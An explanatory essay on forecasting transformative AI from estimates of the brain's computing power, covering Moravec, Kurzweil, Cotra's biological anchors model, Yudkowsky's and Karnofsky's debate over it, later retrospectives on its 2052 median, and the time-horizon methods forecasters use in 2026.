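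The basic method is to estimate how many operations per second a brain performs, then extend the trend in computing power to find the year when machines will perform as many. The forecaster assumes that a machine with the brain's computing power will soon have the brain's abilities.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina to 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain, and forecast that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) retells the forecast in a largely invented dialogue and credits Moravec with getting the hardware nearly right. Supercomputers reached that speed before 2010, but human-level AI didn't follow.

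As an estimate of what it takes to run a capable network, 10^13 was not absurd. One copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about that many operations per second to write 100 tokens a second. But training V4 Pro took about 10^25 FLOP, which would have kept Moravec's machine busy for a very long time:

- 10^25 FLOP / 10^13 FLOP/s = 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years

Moravec's estimate leaves out training. Yudkowsky points out that this wasn't a foolish omission in 1988, when researchers typically wrote a program, such as one for chess, and then ran it. Few AI systems needed a training phase, and nobody could train a network more than a few layers deep.

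Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future, calculated in 2001 that matching a human brain takes 2 × 10^16 operations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023, and a computer with ten billion times the brain's computing power to cost the same in 2049. The 2023 date was too early. Reaching his figure with V100 chips would take 200 chips and $2 million, and newer chips had not brought the price down to $1,000 by 2023. Supercomputers had passed his figure by then, but without becoming as intelligent as people.

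At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why the trend would continue unchanged once machines could do research thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil answered that the machines' research was what would keep the trend going.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned Carlsmith's report. She wanted to date "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When she shared her report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of the numbers were still in flux. The blogger Scott Alexander explains her method in *Biological Anchors* (2022):

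1. **The brain's computation.** Cotra starts from 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range.
2. **The size of the network.** She assumes that human designs are about ten times less efficient than evolution's, so the network needs 10^16 FLOP/s. At ten operations per second for each parameter, that makes 10^15 parameters.
3. **The training requirement.** Scaling laws of the time implied that training such a network would take at least 10^30 FLOP.
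4. **Falling costs.** Better algorithms reduce the requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase what developers can afford.
5. **The date.** Transformative AI becomes possible when the two lines meet.

Step 2 is the larger-network view in numerical form. Cotra's network has as many parameters as the high estimate of the brain's synapses, or about 360 times as many as Kimi K3. (Yudkowsky quotes her figure as 3 × 10^14, which is still within the range for the brain.)

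The training requirement depends on what Cotra calls the horizon, which is how long it takes for the network to get feedback on its performance. A slot machine player gets feedback in a second, but a company founder may wait ten years for it. Each training example takes more computation when the horizon is longer. Cotra estimated the training requirement in six ways, three of which assumed different horizons, and gave each of these "anchors" a weight.

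| Anchor | What it is based on | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, feedback in hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, feedback in years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Lifetime | One brain's computation while growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
| Evolution | All animals' computation since neurons appeared | 10^41 | 10% |
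| Genome | A network with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10^33 | 10% |

Epoch AI notes that the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

GPT-4's training compute was about 20 times the lifetime anchor in 2023, but GPT-4 did not transform the world, so that anchor was too low. The evolution anchor is the product of 10^16 seconds of animal life, 10^20 animals alive at any time, and 10^5 FLOP/s per animal. The figure per animal is so small because nearly all the animals counted are nematodes, which are tiny worms.

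In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so the medium-horizon network would have cost ten quadrillion dollars to train. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, after which spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of GDP. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

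### How much does the assumed size matter?

Cotra's model uses wide ranges of values, but a simplified version with single numbers shows which assumptions matter. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, while the medium-horizon anchor is 10^33 FLOP. To reach the anchor, effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had to grow by a factor of 10^10. If that took the 32 years to 2052, effective compute grew on average by a factor of 10^(10/32), or 2.05, per year.

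Suppose the network could be ten times smaller. Each training example would take a tenth of the computation, and if the network also needed a tenth as many examples, training would take a hundredth of the total. That leaves eight powers of ten to cross:

- Same growth: 32 × 8/10 ≈ 26 years, or 2046

Now suppose instead that algorithms make training 3 times as efficient each year, not 1.3 times as Cotra assumed. Effective compute would then grow 2.05 × 3 / 1.3 ≈ 4.7 times a year:

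- Same network: 10 / log10(4.7) ≈ 15 years, or 2035

The table adds a network the size of K3.

| Parameters needed | Algorithms improve 1.3 times a year | Algorithms improve 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2052 | 2035 |
| 10^14 | 2046 | 2032 |
| 2.8 × 10^12 (Kimi K3) | 2036 | 2027 |

Nobody knows whether a network the size of K3 would be enough, so these are not forecasts. The calculation also counts some progress twice if a smaller network is enough because of better algorithms. But it shows that tripling efficiency every year brings the date forward more than making the network ten times smaller. Tripling efficiency also makes the assumed size matter less, because developers achieve each tenfold increase sooner.

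Alexander tried a different set of changes in 2022, using Cotra's spreadsheet. He assumed faster progress in algorithms, but also lower spending, slower economic growth and a slower fall in prices, and he changed the weights. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But some of the changes made the date earlier and others made it later, which hid how much the result depended on algorithms.

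### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argues that the brain's operations per second are no better a guide to when human-level AI will arrive than its power consumption, because brains and chips differ as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy. Nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Alexander illustrates the same worry with a hypothetical Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and predicts that ships will do so too once they are as big as the moon.

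In Yudkowsky's account, the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can read only the first off a graph. He was confident that someone with enough knowledge could build a mind at least as powerful as a person's with fewer operations per second than a brain uses, partly because chips can perform many steps in a row and synapses are noisy.

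He also tested Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against the past. If that rate had held since 2017, researchers could have matched GPT-2 using pre-transformer methods and only about twice as much compute. Later measurements support his doubts, since even Epoch AI's low estimate is that transformers reduce the compute needed at large scale by a factor of 10 to 50.

Yudkowsky gave sparse experts as an example of a technique that could make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, though he didn't expect that one to succeed. All the largest open models of 2026 use sparse experts. He was also too pessimistic about existing methods. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of the brain, would level off at about the ability he expected GPT-4 to have. Nobody has run that exact test, but networks much smaller than the brain have far surpassed GPT-4, with changes to their design and training.

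His last complaint was that forecasters have been putting human-level AI about thirty years away for decades, an observation he credits to the writer Charles Platt. Cotra's median date was also almost exactly thirty years away.

### What Cotra's defenders replied

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had mistaken the model's purpose. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he argues that the model gives a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. If training a brain-sized network would work, then by the time anyone can afford it, someone will probably have built transformative AI that way or more cheaply. A new kind of AI would only make it arrive sooner. He makes the same case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

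Treating the estimate as an upper limit answers the objection based on the brain's 20-watt power use, because an upper limit doesn't require machines to compute as brains do. But the limit holds only if the expensive approach works. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, while Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design probably would. Cotra herself used the result as a "rough central estimate" rather than an upper limit, because she thought some of her other assumptions might make the date too early.

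Yudkowsky had trouble reconciling his claims that Cotra's estimate was uninformative and that it was predictably too late. In the dialogue, he concedes that criticism of this is partly fair. He separates the claims by saying that the brain comparison tells us very little and that he expects AI sooner for other reasons.

Karnofsky, whose own median forecast in 2021 was about 2060, also defended Moravec. By that standard, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive, since most people then thought human-level AI was far off. This defense is generous, because the forecast failed, but the people who ignored the subject in 1988 may turn out to have been further off.

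### What went wrong with the 2052 forecast

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson published a version of her model in which AI speeds up AI research, and this change brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with five years of data, and the model gave 2030 with the corrected inputs.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander draws on Crox's work and finds that Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computing, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They didn't account for developers letting training runs go on for longer. Alexander mainly blames their assumption about algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year. Epoch AI measured it at 200%, or a threefold gain. By his figures, effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, compared with the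 3.6 times they had expected.

Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one study, by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed even slower progress for a transformative network, because she expected it to be harder to improve than a classifier with a clear test, but this adjustment went in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

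A single wrong input could make the forecast so inaccurate partly because the model didn't account for uncertainty in that input. Alexander cites the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who had pointed out that Cotra used fixed values for the rates of progress, which made the final range of dates too narrow. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical.

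However, Alexander is comparing Cotra's forecast of 2052 with newer forecasts. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say how accurate her forecast was. If progress stalled, 2052 could still turn out to be more accurate than 2030.

His corrected rate does allow a rough check against present systems. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2026, they cut the compute required by a factor of 3^6, or about 730:

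- Short horizon: 10^30 / 730 ≈ 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP
- Medium horizon: 10^33 / 730 ≈ 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP

Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about a third of the short-horizon requirement but nearly 3,000 times less than the medium-horizon one. This is consistent with networks having done best on tasks where a computer can check the answer at once and worst on tasks where success takes months to judge. Cotra's training requirement could still prove roughly right even if a network needs far fewer parameters than she assumed, because developers can use the compute to train a smaller network for longer.

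### What commenters disputed

David Schneider-Joseph questioned the step that sets the size of the network. In a comment reprinted in Alexander's *Open Thread 422*, he wrote that Cotra judged machines to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. (Alexander's summary gives the adjustment as a single factor of ten.) Cotra based her estimate on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the V100 chip with the brain. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, although networks improved enormously over that time. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

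*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) objects to the whole approach. Multiplying five rough guesses, each off by about a factor of two, typically gives a result off by less than a factor of five, because some of the errors cancel. But averaging several anchors helps only if each has some connection to the answer. Alexander had defended the nematodes by saying that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the plausible one in the middle. The critic replies that a method that can produce such strange anchors gives no reason to trust the middle one.

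The critic also blames the error on Cotra's model counting only the computation used in training. Models improved after 2024 partly because developers let them compute for longer before answering. A commenter on the critique replied that this soon costs more than hiring a person, and that its effect is small compared with the many powers of ten gained in training. Alexander also thinks the effect was too small to explain an error of twenty years.

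Another comment on the same post suggests that institutions tend to get reports whose conclusions don't shock them, which is hard to test. Cotra knew of only two systematic studies of algorithmic progress, so she had little basis for a much higher rate, but she chose to lower the rate she had.

### What forecasters use in 2026

Forecasters now rely more on what AI models can do than on the size of the brain. They use METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores on many tests into one number so that a forecaster can extend the trend even after models have solved some of the tests. Other measures, such as OpenAI's record of how many research tasks its agents finish without help, track how much AI is speeding up its own development, as it does in Davidson's model.

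A forecast from time horizons works much like the older ones, with a trend and a threshold. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI would begin to speed up its own development seriously at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. Starting from one working week in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach:

- Three working weeks: log2(3) × 3.6 ≈ 6 months, or May 2027
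- Thirteen working weeks: log2(13) × 3.6 ≈ 13 months, or the end of 2027

Alexander warns that the threshold might look quite different on METR's scale. It is also a guess, as the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain was. But researchers can compare this guess with how models at each time horizon perform, and revise it every few months. They can't check a brain-based threshold this way until a network reaches it.

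Part of Cotra's method does not depend on the brain. According to the critic of Alexander's retrospective, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised her framework and reportedly based the scenario *AI 2027* on it after replacing her anchors with his own estimates of the compute required. A review posted below Cotra's announcement had recommended using the framework this way, comparing it to a climate model that people can run with their own assumptions.

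A few people still work on the anchors. The draft *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* uses a method based on thermodynamics to re-estimate how much computation evolution performed. A better estimate could tighten Karnofsky's upper limit, but it couldn't show how small a network could be.
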